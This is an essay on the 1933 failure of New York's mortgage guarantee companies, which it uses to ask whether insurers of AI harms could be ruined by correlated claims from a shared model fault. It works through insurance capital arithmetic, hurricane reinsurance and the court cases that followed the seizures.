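# The failure of mortgage insurers in the 1930s as a precedent for insuring simultaneous AI failures

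## How insurance spreads risk, and what happens when losses arrive together

In insurance, many people or firms each pay a small, certain sum into a common fund, which covers the losses of the few who suffer them. It works best when the losses are unrelated, like house fires in different towns. In 1933 New York State took over a group of companies that had guaranteed mortgage payments to investors, after borrowers across the market had defaulted together. Insurers are now starting to cover harm from artificial intelligence (AI), and many AI products depend on the same few underlying models. The question is whether this insurance could fail as the mortgage guarantees did if a single technical fault produced claims from a great many customers at once.

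The case for thinking so rests on four premises:

1. Insurers funded for independent losses fail when their losses share a cause.
2. This is why the mortgage guarantee companies failed.
3. AI harms can share a technical cause.
4. AI insurers are exposed to such an event and do not have adequate funds for it.

If all four premises are true, AI insurance may fail in the same way as mortgage insurance did in the 1930s. Premises 2 to 4 depend on history and on facts about AI and its insurers. Premise 1 is mostly arithmetic and applies as much to fire and hurricane insurance as to AI insurance.

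### Premiums, reserves, capital and reinsurance

An insurer with 10,000 customers, each of whom has a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in any year, should expect about 100 claims a year, costing $100 million. To break even, it has to charge each customer a premium, the price of the policy, of at least $10,000. It charges more than that to pay staff and brokers and give its owners a return.

An insurer puts part of its premium income into a reserve to pay claims that customers have already made or that it expects them to make. Reserves are often large because claims can take years to settle, but they cover only what the insurer expects to pay. If claims exceed that amount, the insurer draws on its capital, meaning its own funds. HMRC's *Economic basis of insurance*, a page from the British tax authority's internal manual, explains that most insurers need this capital because they cannot ask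 policyholders for more money after a bad year, and that in a shareholder-owned company it comes from investors who hope for a return.

That return is expensive to provide. The insurance broker Aon estimates in *Reinsurance Market Dynamics* (2026) that shareholders' capital in reinsurance costs 8 to 10% a year. *Should the Government Provide Insurance for Catastrophes?* (Cummins, 2005) lists further costs, including the double taxation of dividends and the burden of regulation. For these reasons, no insurer holds enough capital to survive every conceivable year. Each insurer chooses a small target probability of insolvency, say one in 200 a year, and holds enough capital to meet it.

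Insurers have other ways to contain a loss. A policy limit is the most the insurer will pay under one policy, $1 million in the example. Reinsurance is insurance that an insurer buys against its own losses, often from a company that sells the same protection to insurers on other continents.

### Why growth stops helping

Suppose an insurer has N policies of the same kind. Let s² be the variance of the loss on one policy, a measure of how far that loss tends to stray from its average. Let r be the correlation between the losses on any two policies, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The variance of the total loss then consists of N terms of s², one for each policy, plus N(N − 1) terms of rs², one for each policy paired with each other policy. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average loss per policy:

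s²(1/N + (1 − 1/N)r)

If r is zero, the variance is s²/N, which shrinks toward zero as the insurer adds customers. This is the law of large numbers, the statistical foundation of insurance. If r is above zero, the variance instead approaches s²r, and selling more policies cannot reduce it below that level.

Cummins, an insurance economist at the Wharton School, calculates how much capital an insurer needs, assuming that losses follow a normal distribution and premiums cover the expected loss. If risks are independent, the capital needed per policy falls toward zero as the company grows, although total capital still has to rise. Capital per policy also falls when risks are correlated, but only to a floor that depends on the average covariance between policies.

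Even a small correlation can matter. With 10,000 policies and an r of just 0.01, the expression in brackets is about 0.0101, compared with 0.0001 if the policies were independent. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is therefore about ten times as large. An underwriter who compared policies two at a time would hardly notice a correlation of 0.01.

### A worked example

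If claims against the insurer with 10,000 policies are independent, the yearly number has a standard deviation of about 10, and a 1-in-200 year brings about 126 claims. Its premiums cover 100 claims, so it needs $26 million in capital to pay the other 26.

Each policy could still have about a 1% yearly chance of a claim, but with half of that chance coming from a single event that has a 1% probability each year and hits half the policies when it happens. The expected number of claims would still be about 100, with 50 from ordinary causes and 50 from the 1% chance of 5,000 claims. But because the event happens in one year out of 100, a 1-in-200 year would include it and have about 5,050 claims.

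| | Independent claims | Half the risk from one event |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims a year | 100 | 100 |
| Claims in a typical year | about 100 | about 50 |
| Claims in a 1-in-200 year | about 126 | about 5,050 |
| Capital required | $26 million | $4.95 billion |
| Capital per policy | $2,600 | $495,000 |
| Capital per policy with 1 million policies | about $260 | $495,000 |

To cover the shared event, the insurer needs about 40 times the total funds (premiums plus capital) that it would need for independent claims, and about 190 times the capital. If it had prepared only for independent claims, it would have $126 million to cover $5.05 billion in claims, and could pay about two and a half cents on the dollar. Growing a hundredfold cuts the capital needed per policy by nine-tenths when claims are independent, but does not reduce it when the insurer faces the shared event.

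These figures also show why an insurer might be tempted to hold too little capital. At Aon's 8 to 10%, capital of $2,600 costs $210 to $260 a year, a small addition to a $10,000 premium. Capital of $495,000 costs $40,000 to $50,000 a year, less whatever the insurer earns by investing it. Few customers would pay that much to be rid of a risk with an expected cost of $10,000. An insurer that recognises the shared event may therefore be unable to sell the policy, while a competitor that overlooks it can offer a price customers will accept.

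*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, gives a formula for the same case, a portfolio in which one common failure occurs with probability q. As the portfolio grows, the variance of the average loss approaches q(1 − q) times the square of the gap between the expected loss with the failure and without it. In the worked example, q is 0.01 and the gap is about half a claim per policy, so the standard deviation across 10,000 policies is close to 500 claims, compared with 10 if losses were independent. This corresponds to an r of about 0.25.

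Even an insurer that measured this correlation correctly could still hold too little capital. If it assumed that claims followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 500, it would conclude that a 1-in-200 year brings about 1,400 claims and would hold roughly a quarter of the capital it needs. The normal distribution poorly describes a business that has about 50 claims in almost every year and 5,000 in the others. Jaffee's *Commentary*, a published response to Cummins, describes a more fundamental problem. When losses have "fat tails", meaning that enormous losses are not vanishingly rare, an insurer that splits its money between two catastrophe risks may take on more total risk than if it had kept to one. The worked example is less extreme because the policy limit caps every claim at $1 million.

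### Single large losses, underpricing and contagion

A single enormous claim can cost an insurer a great deal of money without any correlation between losses. Kevin Kalinich, a managing director at Aon who works on cyber risk, thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring AI agent, but not an upstream failure that produced a thousand losses at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies* gives the figure as 1,000 or 10,000 claims. A thousand losses of $400 million each would total $400 billion, half of the world's reinsurance capital, which Jimenez-Sanchez (2026), in *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1*, puts at $800 billion using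 Aon's figures.

A policy limit caps how much each customer can recover, which protects the insurer well against a single large loss. It does little against a thousand losses at once, because it doesn't cap the number of customers who claim. In the worked example, the insurer is ruined even though every policy has a limit.

Underpricing is a separate problem. An insurer that charges $8,000 for a risk with an expected cost of $10,000 loses money on average every year, even if the claims are perfectly independent. In a recent example from Florida, *This time the Sunshine State's issues are man-made* describes at least four property insurers becoming insolvent after three years without a direct hurricane hit. *Evolution of the Florida Residential Property Insurance Market* links the insolvencies of that period to a flood of litigation, fraud and a long run of underwriting losses. The lawsuits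 were themselves a shared cause, since they raised the cost of claims across the state. But they built up over years, and an insurer whose costs rise gradually has a chance to raise its prices, which it does not have in a common shock.

In practice, a hidden common shock leads to underpricing. In 99 years out of 100, the insurer in the example collects enough for 100 claims and pays about 50, so its managers may well decide that they have been overcharging. There is about a 78% chance that the event will not occur in 25 years, so most such insurers would have excellent results throughout that period, and a competitor could use those results to justify halving its premiums. Catastrophe insurers are familiar with the problem. Insured losses from natural catastrophes were $107 billion in 2025, well below the $140 billion implied by the long-term trend. Swiss Re Institute's *Natural catastrophes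 in 2025* (2026) attributes the shortfall to luck, because no major hurricane struck the United States. Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) warns that a year without a hurricane landfall can make the market complacent, leading to lower prices and looser terms.

Contagion is the hardest of these to tell apart from a common shock, because both produce many claims in the same month. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) divides cyber risks into idiosyncratic ones, which are particular to one policyholder; systematic ones, which come from common factors; and systemic ones, which spread through connected systems or arise from strategic interaction. A flaw in a program that thousands of firms run is a common factor, while a worm that copies itself from one firm's network to the next is contagion. The paper applies classical actuarial methods to common factors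 but argues that contagion needs other tools, such as the network models that epidemiologists use, since the damage depends on who is connected to whom. Cutting those connections can also stop contagion partway. People in the insurance trade do not keep to these definitions. Kalinich calls his upstream failure "systemic", although a fault at one provider that disables all its customers is a common factor in the paper's terms.

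### Why insurers still sell hurricane cover

One storm can damage most of the houses on a stretch of coast in a single night, so hurricane losses are highly correlated. Insurers still sell hurricane cover, which suggests that correlation alone is not enough to ruin an insurer.

Hurricane Andrew struck Florida and Louisiana in 1992 and cost insurers about $16.5 billion, $15 billion of it in Florida. An estimated 11 insurers became insolvent because of their accumulated exposure, and another 30 lost a quarter of their surplus (their capital), according to InsuranceNewsNet's *A.M. BestTV*, which reports the findings of an insurance rating agency. These companies had too many policies in the path of one storm and too little money to cover the losses, as premise 1 describes.

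But hurricane cover did not disappear, mainly because insurers can spread the risk geographically. Cummins points out that risks that are dependent within a region may be independent across the world. A tornado in the American Midwest, for example, has no bearing on one in Australia. A Florida insurer can therefore pass its storm risk to a reinsurer that also covers Japanese earthquakes and European floods, for which the Florida storm is one risk among many. Slide, a Florida company, arranged $3.98 billion of reinsurance against a first catastrophe in 2026–27, according to Willard (2026), *Slide renews $5.463bn of total aggregate reinsurance limit*. Aon found that Florida insurers bought $5 billion to $7 billion more cover at the 2026 midyear renewals than before.

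When reinsurers run short of capital, investors can supply more by buying catastrophe bonds. These bonds pay interest, but holders lose some or all of their principal if a specified disaster occurs. *Cat bond issuance hits $20bn at fastest pace in 2026* (Evans, 2026) puts the market at more than $66 billion. Cummins explained the bonds' appeal two decades earlier. A $100 billion hurricane, though a huge loss for insurers, is small relative to the world's securities markets. Storms also have little to do with share prices, so the bonds do not fall when investors' other holdings do.

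Insurers also have a reasonable idea of how bad a storm can be. Verisk, which builds catastrophe models, uses a simulated catalogue of 100,000 years of events, far longer than any historical record. The estimates are still rough. Verisk puts the average yearly insured property loss from natural catastrophes at $171 billion, while Swiss Re Institute's trend for 2026 is $148 billion, though some of the gap presumably reflects differences in what each counts. But an insurer with such a model can see which of its policies the same storm would hit, then price them and buy reinsurance accordingly. Terrorism losses are correlated too, but terrorists change their tactics, so past attacks are a poor guide to the next one. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers cut back their terrorism cover, and the federal government became the reinsurer of last resort.

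Florida's insurers have needed help from the state as well. In 1993, a special legislative session created the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, which reimburses insurers for part of their hurricane losses (Insurance Journal, *25 Years Later*, 2017). Insurers also introduced separate hurricane deductibles, the part of a loss that the homeowner pays. Jaffee, writing in 2006 after several bad seasons, thought Florida's public plans had survived only because they had high deductibles and could add charges to later premiums. Those charges let the plans go back to policyholders for more money, which HMRC notes most private insurers cannot do.

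The margin this leaves is uncertain. Evans (2026), in *Cat 5 Florida hurricanes could drive $300bn plus insurance market loss*, reports a Swiss Re estimate that a category 5 hurricane hitting Miami or Tampa Bay could cost insurers more than $300 billion. That is well under the $800 billion of global reinsurance capital, and primary insurers would bear some of the loss themselves. But the $800 billion also backs every other risk that reinsurers have taken on. Cummins made the same point about American property insurers, whose $400 billion of capital in 2004 backed all their lines of business in every state, so only a fraction was available for a disaster in Florida. He also thought that even securities markets could not fully absorb some events, such as a severe earthquake in Tokyo, with estimated losses of $2.1 trillion to $3.3 trillion.

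Jaffee puts less blame on the size of catastrophes than on managers who fear for their jobs if a catastrophe bankrupts the firm, regulators who discourage reinsurance, and customers who think disaster less likely than the insurer does. He thinks capital markets should have no special trouble with catastrophes, because an investor with a diversified portfolio can hold a small piece of each insurer, even a badly diversified one. He also notes that the United States had active private markets for hurricane, earthquake and terrorism risk only 15 years before he wrote. If he is right, a well-organised market could carry more correlated risk than the insurers of his day were willing to.

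Under either economist's account, an insurer that sets its capital as though its losses were independent is still exposed when they arrive together, so the hurricane test does not refute premise 1. But the premise applies only to insurers "funded for independent losses". Florida's insurers today face the same kind of storm that bankrupted companies during Andrew, and they can survive one if they have bought enough protection from reinsurers and investors whose results elsewhere are normal that year. Far fewer reinsurers and investors would be able to sell that protection if one cause produced losses in every region at once and also lowered the value of investments.

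## The New York mortgage guarantee companies and their failure in 1933

A mortgage guarantee company promised to pay investors the interest and principal due on a mortgage if the borrower stopped paying. In New York the business grew out of title insurance, which protects a buyer or lender if someone else turns out to have a claim to the property. New York first permitted title insurance companies in 1885 (Snowden 2013, *Mortgage Banking in the United States, 1870–1940*). Some of them were guaranteeing mortgage payments by the early 1900s, and the state amended its law in 1904 to allow this. A 1911 amendment let the companies buy and sell the mortgages they guaranteed, so a single firm could now make a loan, guarantee it and sell it to the public.

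### How a loan became a guaranteed investment

*Bowers v. Lawyers Mortgage Co* (Butler, 1932), a US Supreme Court opinion in a tax case, describes how one of the larger firms worked in the early 1920s. The Lawyers Mortgage Company appraised a borrower's property, had a title insurer check the title, and lent the money, less its fees. The borrower signed a bond, a written promise to repay, and gave the company a mortgage on the property. The company then sold the loan and used the proceeds to make another. Investors who bought a whole loan received a "policy of mortgage guarantee" with it, and those who bought part of a loan received a participation certificate on much the same terms.

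The company went on collecting the borrower's payments as the investor's agent. It usually passed on interest at half a percentage point less than the borrower paid and called the difference a premium. In exchange, it guaranteed the principal and the on-time payment of interest. To collect the principal, the investor had to wait for the loan to fall due and then demand the money in writing, after which the company had up to 18 months to pay. Snowden explains that this delay was meant to give the company time to foreclose on the property and sell it.

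Most of the loans ran for only three to five years, far too short for a building's owner to pay off the mortgage. Borrowers expected to renew the loan when it fell due or repay it with money from another lender, while investors expected their money back on that date. In the law review study *Mortgage Banks*, Finkelstein and Clarke (1937) point out that this arrangement was fairly safe while lenders were competing for business, but that nobody had provided for a time when new loans were unavailable.

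Brower, in *In re the Rehabilitation of the Bond & Mortgage Guarantee Co*, a New York court opinion, describes one investor's purchase. On 9 May 1930 Herbert Frey paid $10,000 for a certificate in a $115,200 mortgage. His sister bought another for the same amount, and about 31 investors held certificates in the mortgage altogether. In this case, the Title Guarantee and Trust Company sold the certificates and held the mortgage for the investors, while the Bond and Mortgage Guarantee Company provided the guarantee. Frey's certificate paid 5.5%, or $550 a year. If the borrower paid the usual half point more, the interest on Frey's share was $600 a year, and the companies kept $50 of it for collecting the money and bearing the risk of default.

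Frey had a single-mortgage certificate, so his investment depended on one identifiable property and on the guarantee. A group certificate instead gave its holder an interest in a pool of mortgages. *Matter of People (Tit. Mtge. Guar. Co.)* (Lehman, 1934), an opinion of New York's highest court, describes the pools of a company in Buffalo. The company deposited mortgages with a trust company, sold certificates up to the pool's total principal, and promised to repay each certificate ten years after issue, regardless of when the mortgages fell due. Companies that issued group certificates could also replace a mortgage in the pool with another of at least the same face value, as Snowden notes, so the holder could not be sure which properties would back the certificate a year later.

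The courts treated the two kinds of certificate differently. Brower held that investors like Frey owned part of the mortgage itself. Lehman decided that the Buffalo company was the real debtor on its group certificates and that the pooled mortgages were only its collateral, even though the wording "assigned" the holder a share in the mortgages. Buying a group certificate was therefore closer to lending money to the guarantee company than to buying part of a mortgage.

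### Growth in the 1920s

New York had 12 mortgage guarantee companies in 1921 and about 50 by 1930, when they had guaranteed $3 billion of mortgages (Snowden 2010, *The Anatomy of a Residential Mortgage Crisis*). That was equivalent to one-tenth of all residential mortgage debt in the United States, although some of the guaranteed loans were on offices and hotels (Fishback, Rose and Snowden 2013, *The Patchwork Mortgage Market in the 1920s*). Companies in other states also sold guarantees, but Snowden estimates that 50 of them together wrote only about half as much as the New York companies.

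Until then, the companies' record had been very good. The Home Title Insurance Company, a relatively small firm, guaranteed 6,400 loans before 1920, and fewer than 200 of them became seriously delinquent or required foreclosure. In the worked example, the insurer facing a shared event would usually have a good record too.

New York law also encouraged investors by expressly allowing trustees, from 1918, to put trust money into shares of mortgages that met certain conditions. Davis (1934), in *The Status of Legislation Relative to Guaranteed Mortgage Certificates*, recalls that almost everyone had regarded guaranteed mortgages and certificates as the safest kind of investment open to trustees, savings banks and insurers. Finkelstein and Clarke looked at lists of holders after the collapse and found mostly small tradesmen, charities and institutions investing trust funds. They found few bankers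 or wealthy investors, and took this as a sign that people who understood finance had known better than to invest. The lists alone cannot prove that, since wealthy investors may simply have preferred other investments.

About two-thirds of the $3 billion was in whole loans, each sold to one buyer. The companies put the rest, nearly $1 billion, in trust and sold certificates against it. Most of those certificates were of Frey's type, backed by a single mortgage. At the end of 1933, group certificates made up $173 million, just under a tenth, of the $1.81 billion of guarantees in the official default statistics.

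Most of the guarantees covered individual mortgages rather than the pools that resemble modern mortgage-backed securities. The typical investor owned one guaranteed mortgage, or a piece of one. The same few companies had guaranteed tens of thousands of these otherwise separate loans, so if many borrowers defaulted together, their investors would all turn to those companies for payment.

### Delay, forbearance and seizure

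The first sign of trouble came in 1931, when nearly all of the companies began to postpone repaying principal. In the early 1930s, households were drawing down their savings and many lenders were short of money, so borrowers often could not refinance loans that fell due. A guarantee company then had to find a new investor or pay the old one itself. The 18-month clause let the companies legally delay repayment for a while, and they used it throughout 1931 and 1932 in the hope that business would recover.

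The state's Insurance Department, which supervised the companies, hoped for the same thing. It examined every company each year, and did so more often and more thoroughly after 1931, but by 1932 it had not closed one major company. Such leniency toward a weak firm is known as forbearance. Outstanding guarantees fell only slightly, from $2.87 billion in 1930 to $2.82 billion in 1932, when 47 companies remained.

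Forbearance ended with the national bank holiday of March 1933, when the federal government closed the banks to stop bank runs. State regulators ordered the guarantee companies to stop selling guarantees and paying dividends. Five months later the department seized 18 of them. George Van Schaick, the superintendent of insurance, took over Frey's guarantor on 2 August under a court order, and the Buffalo company on 14 August. These companies had assets more than forty times as large as all the liquidations the department had handled since it opened in 1859, according to a special investigator whom Snowden cites.

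The 18 companies had guaranteed just under $1 billion of whole loans and about $0.8 billion of loans behind certificates. More than 200,000 investors held the certificates, an average of about $4,000 each. Loans with a total principal of $1.1 billion were in default, and the rate was worst behind the certificates. Snowden reproduces the investigator's figures for 31 December 1933:

| | Loans | Principal | Loans in default | Principal in default |
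|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole loans | 121,063 | $972 million | 34% | 46% |
| Behind single-mortgage certificates | 8,535 | $664 million | 57% | 74% |
| Behind group certificates | 11,428 | $173 million | 57% | 82% |
| Total | 141,026 | $1,810 million | 38% | 60% |

In every category, the loans in default were larger on average than the loans still being paid, which helps explain why certificates did worse. Whole loans averaged about $8,000, and many were on houses for one to four families. Loans behind single-mortgage certificates averaged about $78,000, because companies used certificates to divide big loans among many buyers. When a state agency later took over the certificated mortgages, it found that two-thirds of the money was in multifamily buildings and only 8% in dwellings. Nearly all the loans were in New York City or neighboring counties. Loan size is only part of the explanation,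 because the loans in the pools averaged just $15,000 and had the highest default rate by value.

The $1.1 billion is the whole principal of every loan on which the borrower had missed a payment, not the amount that investors lost. According to Finkelstein and Clarke, the amount overdue on those loans was $67 million, about 6% of the principal, or roughly one year's interest at the rates of the time. The $67 million understates the problem, because many of the borrowers presumably had no prospect of catching up, and the companies owed investors the full principal as the loans fell due. The eventual loss depended on how much the buildings would sell for and how long investors could wait.

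### How many companies, and how much money?

Accounts of the collapse give different totals, mostly because they count different things. The 50 companies of 1930 were all the firms in the business in New York, while the 18 were the largest of those the department took over. *Mortgage Companies*, a newspaper report sent from New York in late December 1933, mentions only 14. The report was brief and the investigation was still in progress, so the figure of 18, from the later official inquiry, is probably better.

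The $1.8 billion is harder to reconcile with the $2.8 billion the industry had guaranteed in 1932. The gap arose mainly because many investors had stopped relying on the companies to collect their money. If a guarantor failed to pay, the owner of a whole mortgage could dismiss it as agent and deal with the borrower directly. Certificate holders could not easily do this, because each owned only a part. Finkelstein and Clarke report that during 1933 the companies stopped being the agents for $904 million of mortgages but were still bound by the guarantees. Adding these to the $1.89 billion they give for the remaining guarantees brings the total to $2.79 billion, close to the 1932 figure. The usual figure of $1.8 billion therefore leaves out about a third of what the companies had guaranteed.

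The Insurance Department tried to reduce this liability by obtaining releases from investors who dismissed their guarantor. Davis notes that some investors accused the superintendent of obtaining the releases by duress.

These totals exclude the Prudence Company, which had guaranteed $107 million of mortgages and certificates. It operated under the state's banking law, and the superintendent of banks took it over in September 1934. Frey's guarantor alone had $350 million of participation certificates outstanding, according to Judge Hand of the federal appeals court.

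### Why "bankruptcy" is the wrong word

The federal Bankruptcy Act did not apply to insurance corporations, which state insurance departments wound up instead. The Union Guarantee and Mortgage Company, founded in 1926 and one of the seized companies, still asked a federal court in 1934 to let it reorganise under a new section of the Act. Van Schaick objected, and the judge dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction because the company was an insurer (Patterson, 1934, *In re Union Guarantee & Mortgage Co*). It called its guarantee a "policy" and the investor "the assured", had always submitted to the superintendent's supervision, and described its business as insurance in its tax returns. Patterson added that investors had bought the guarantees on the understanding that the superintendent, not a bankruptcy trustee, would take charge if the company got into difficulty.

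It is less clear than this decision suggests that these firms were insurers, which matters for any comparison with insurance today. Two years earlier, the Supreme Court had held that the Lawyers Mortgage Company was not an insurance company for federal tax purposes. Butler agreed that its guarantees were legally insurance contracts. But they produced less than a third of its income, and most of the rest came from loan fees and interest, so he considered the insurance incidental to its lending business. Patterson distinguished Union's case because the company had earned considerably more from guarantees than from lending fees over the previous five years. On either view, the promise to investors was insurance. Unlike ordinary insurers, however, the companies had usually made the loans they insured.

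New York law gave the superintendent two ways to deal with a failing insurer. In rehabilitation, he took possession of the company's property and ran its business while trying to remove the causes of the trouble. The company did not have to be insolvent, and its owners could get it back if it recovered. In liquidation, he took title to its property, sold it and paid the creditors. All the large guarantee companies began in rehabilitation. The court orders placing them there usually barred certificate holders from suing the company or the superintendent, so that no creditor could get ahead of the others.

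The rehabilitation plan for Frey's guarantor included a new company, the Bond and Mortgage Guarantee Corporation, formed on the day of the seizure with $3.2 million from the old company's assets. The new company was to look after the mortgages and preserve what remained of the business, and its profits were to go to the old company's creditors.

### The Schackno Act and the Mortgage Commission

The seizures left certificate holders with a practical problem because their contracts let only the company decide whether to foreclose on a borrower or give him more time, and did not provide for the company's failure. Thirty-one strangers with shares in one mortgage could change its terms only if all of them agreed, whereas the owner of a whole loan could negotiate with the borrower without anyone else's consent.

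The Schackno Act, which took effect in May 1933, gave the superintendent power to manage the mortgages behind the certificates. He could collect payments, foreclose, and either distribute the money or hold it back to protect the property. Under the Act, a plan could also change the terms of a mortgage for all of its certificate holders if those with two-thirds of the principal consented and a court approved. At first, holders needed the support of one-third of the investors in their series to propose their own plan, but the legislature reduced this to 15% in 1934.

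The trust company that held the Buffalo pools argued that the Act violated the constitutional ban on state laws that impair contracts. Lehman upheld the Act. He accepted that it interfered with the holders' contracts but thought the emergency justified this. If everyone foreclosed at once, the sales would push down the price of real estate and leave investors with less than an orderly process would give them. The legislature had also found that if holders could press their claims immediately, the companies could pay only a small part of them.

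Frey's mortgage went through this process. In July 1934 the superintendent proposed extending the loan and reducing its interest rate, while leaving the owner in possession of the building. A court issued its final order in September. In the spring of 1935 the mortgage came under the authority of the new Mortgage Commission, and Frey was among the investors who went to court to prevent the transfer.

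The legislature had created the Commission in February 1935, after two difficult years in which, according to Snowden, the Insurance Department made little progress with the certificates. The Commission had 500 employees and took on 15,000 loans with a face value of $686 million. By the time it disbanded in March 1939, only 600 mortgages, written for $25 million, remained unresolved. Resolved mortgages had not necessarily been repaid, since many plans only gave the borrower more time or placed the property under trustees who would manage it for the holders.

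### What the holders recovered

Investors recovered their principal slowly. Between May 1935 and September 1937, holders of certificates under the Commission's control received $32.2 million of principal on an average balance of $450 million. Finkelstein and Clarke attribute more than $7 million of this to special circumstances and put the normal rate of repayment at between 5% and 6% for the whole period. One reason repayment was slow was New York's mortgage moratorium, emergency laws that prevented lenders from foreclosing merely because the principal was overdue, as long as the owner paid the interest and taxes.

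Holders whose borrower kept paying could still be repaid in full. In one mortgage, investors with a $2,700 share received 5.5% interest throughout and their full principal in March 1937, according to *In re the Liquidation of Bond and Mortgage Guarantee Co*. The borrower had been paying 6%, but an appellate court ruled that the holders were entitled only to the 5.5%. Their guarantor entered liquidation in December 1937, after they had been repaid.

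Less fortunate holders had a claim against the guarantor for whatever the mortgage did not cover. The New York Title and Mortgage Company entered liquidation in July 1935 and received more than 40,000 claims, from which the superintendent picked four as test cases. Frankenthaler (1936), in *In re the Liquidation of New York Title & Mortgage Co*, first had to decide whether the claims counted, because state law generally excluded contingent claims, which depend on an event that might never happen, such as a borrower's default. He allowed the claims, for whole loans and both kinds of certificate, because the investors had agreed to collect their money only through the company, so the company owed them that money whether or not the borrower paid.

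Frankenthaler also ruled that each investor must subtract the value of the mortgage from the claim. Stockholders of the company wanted investors to subtract the value of the building instead, which would have made the claims smaller. He rejected this because the investors did not own the buildings and might have to wait years to foreclose. He cited a Kansas case in which an appraiser had valued a $4,000 mortgage on a $3,000 house at $1,800, or 60% of the price of the house. The investor could then claim $2,200, compared with about $1,000 plus the cost of foreclosure under the stockholders' method. An insolvent company would pay only a fraction of either claim.

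It is therefore difficult to give one recovery rate for all the holders. Finkelstein and Clarke describe two investors who trusted the same company equally, one of whom ended up with a fairly good security and the other with a very bad one. Snowden reports a mid-1930s estimate that defaulted real estate securities would return just over half of their face value on average. This is only a rough guide to what certificate holders could expect, because it comes from his account of real estate bonds, a related investment that usually financed a single large building and carried no such guarantee.

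The liquidations continued into the early 1940s. Several official inquiries had found misconduct and inadequate guarantee funds in the industry, and by then the legislature had little interest in repairing it. In 1937 a joint committee that investigated the industry concluded "that the business of guaranteeing mortgages should be prohibited entirely". Snowden reports that the state prohibited the business, and that private mortgage insurance did not return to the United States until the 1950s.

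## Whether correlated defaults caused the failures

State investigators mostly blamed the companies' own conduct. They found that appraisers had inflated building values, managers had backed certificates with bad loans, and the guarantee funds were too small. Finkelstein and Clarke put more weight on the short-term loans, which left the companies owing principal that their borrowers could not repay. The Insurance Department's leniency may also have made matters worse. Premise 2 is that the companies failed because a shared cause made many borrowers default together. Several of these explanations can be true at once, so it helps to ask, for each, whether the companies would have survived without that cause.

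### Losses compared with capital

In 1932 the 47 guarantee companies had $184 million of capital and surplus between them, according to Snowden. At the end of 1933, the 18 seized companies had guaranteed $1,089 million of loans that were in default. If R is the share of this principal that borrowers and foreclosed buildings would eventually yield, the loss is:

$1,089 million × (1 − R)

| Recovery rate (R) | Loss | Loss divided by capital |
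|---|---|---|
| 90% | $109 million | 0.6 |
| 83% | $185 million | 1.0 |
| 70% | $327 million | 1.8 |
| 60% | $436 million | 2.4 |
| 50% | $544 million | 3.0 |

The companies therefore had enough capital only if they could recover at least 83% of the principal. The closest contemporary estimate, for defaulted real estate bonds, was a recovery of just over half. At that rate, the losses would have been about three times capital. The guaranteed loans may have done better than the bonds, because many were on small houses, and Home Title later found that its losses were lowest on single-family homes. But they would have had to do far better for the companies' capital to cover the losses.

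The table also makes the companies look stronger than they were. It compares the capital of all 47 companies with the defaults of only 18, and it omits $904 million of mortgages whose owners had dismissed their guarantor without releasing it from its guarantee. If those mortgages defaulted at the same rate as other whole loans, 46% by value, the total in default was about $1.5 billion. The companies would then have needed to recover 88% of that amount to keep their losses within their capital, and a 50% recovery would have cost them four times their capital.

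The Lawyers Mortgage Company had also invested its capital in real estate mortgages, including some held for the guaranty fund required by state law, according to the plaintiff in the tax case *Dineen v. United States*. In 1920 the company held $7.5 million of mortgages and had $9.6 million of capital and surplus. A fall in New York real estate prices would therefore increase the claims against such a company and reduce the value of the fund meant to pay them.

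These figures support the investigators' complaint that the guarantee funds were too small. That complaint does not compete with premise 2, because the funds were adequate for scattered defaults but far too small for what happened. In 1932 capital was 6.5% of the amount guaranteed. About 3% of Home Title's early loans had run into serious trouble. If 3% of all guaranteed principal had defaulted and the companies had lost half of it, the cost would have been about 1.5% of guarantees, and capital would have covered it four times over.

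New York's title insurance law never tied a company's capital to the amount it guaranteed. The industry had $8.60 of guarantees for every dollar of capital in 1921 and $15.30 in 1932. Some firms may have been much weaker. In May 1926, the Buffalo company had guaranteed $8.6 million and had a surplus of $182,000 beyond its shareholders' paid-in capital, according to Crane (1930) in *People Ex Rel. Title & Mortgage Guarantee Co. v. Burke*.

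To survive a 50% recovery on $1.5 billion of defaults, the industry would have needed about one dollar of capital for every $3.70 it guaranteed. The companies charged half a percent a year, so each dollar of capital would have brought in less than two cents a year in premiums, before the cost of collecting payments and pursuing late borrowers. At the actual ratio of guarantees to capital, each dollar brought in nearly eight cents. Holding enough capital would probably have made the business unprofitable at 1920s prices.

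### How widely the slump spread

Most other lenders did not fare much better than the companies, which suggests that the companies' own mistakes were not the main cause of the defaults. American lenders were foreclosing on about a thousand nonfarm properties a day in 1933, Snowden reports, and more than half of the 12,000 building and loan associations that existed in 1929 had failed by 1941. These associations were small cooperative lenders that financed their members' homes, and they had nothing to do with New York's guarantees.

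Real estate bonds are a closer comparison because they financed large buildings, as most of the certificates did, but carried no guarantee. By 1935, 80% of the bonds were in default, compared with 74% of the principal behind single-mortgage certificates at the end of 1933. So debt on large buildings defaulted on a similar scale with or without a guarantee.

The bond sellers had also lent carelessly, so the slump may not have been the only cause. In 1927 New York's attorney general warned that they were overvaluing properties and mismanaging trust accounts. Many had sold bonds before a building was complete. Some bonds had defaulted by 1926, when vacancies were reportedly rising and rents falling. The bonds may therefore have failed because of bad lending, falling rents or, most likely, both.

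Bonds that guaranteed bank deposits provide a cleaner test, because their issuers did not rely on real estate appraisers. The issuers were surety companies, which promise to pay if someone else fails to meet an obligation, such as finishing a building or repaying a deposit. *Surety Rate-Making*, a 1938 actuarial paper by Lunt, describes how the business went wrong. The companies charged half a percent a year, the same as the mortgage guarantors. For nearly twenty years after the panic of 1907 their results were excellent, with losses averaging perhaps 10% of premiums, and customers and insurance officials thought the price should come down. About one bank in 300 failed each year in the first twenty years of the century, but more than 36 in 300 failed in 1933.

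Lunt thinks the mortgage guarantors had much the same experience. Thirty years of careful records had shown the business to be safe and very profitable, and then the results reversed. He explains that in a depression most kinds of insurers lose customers without facing many more claims, while surety companies also face heavy claims because the depression itself prevents people from meeting their obligations.

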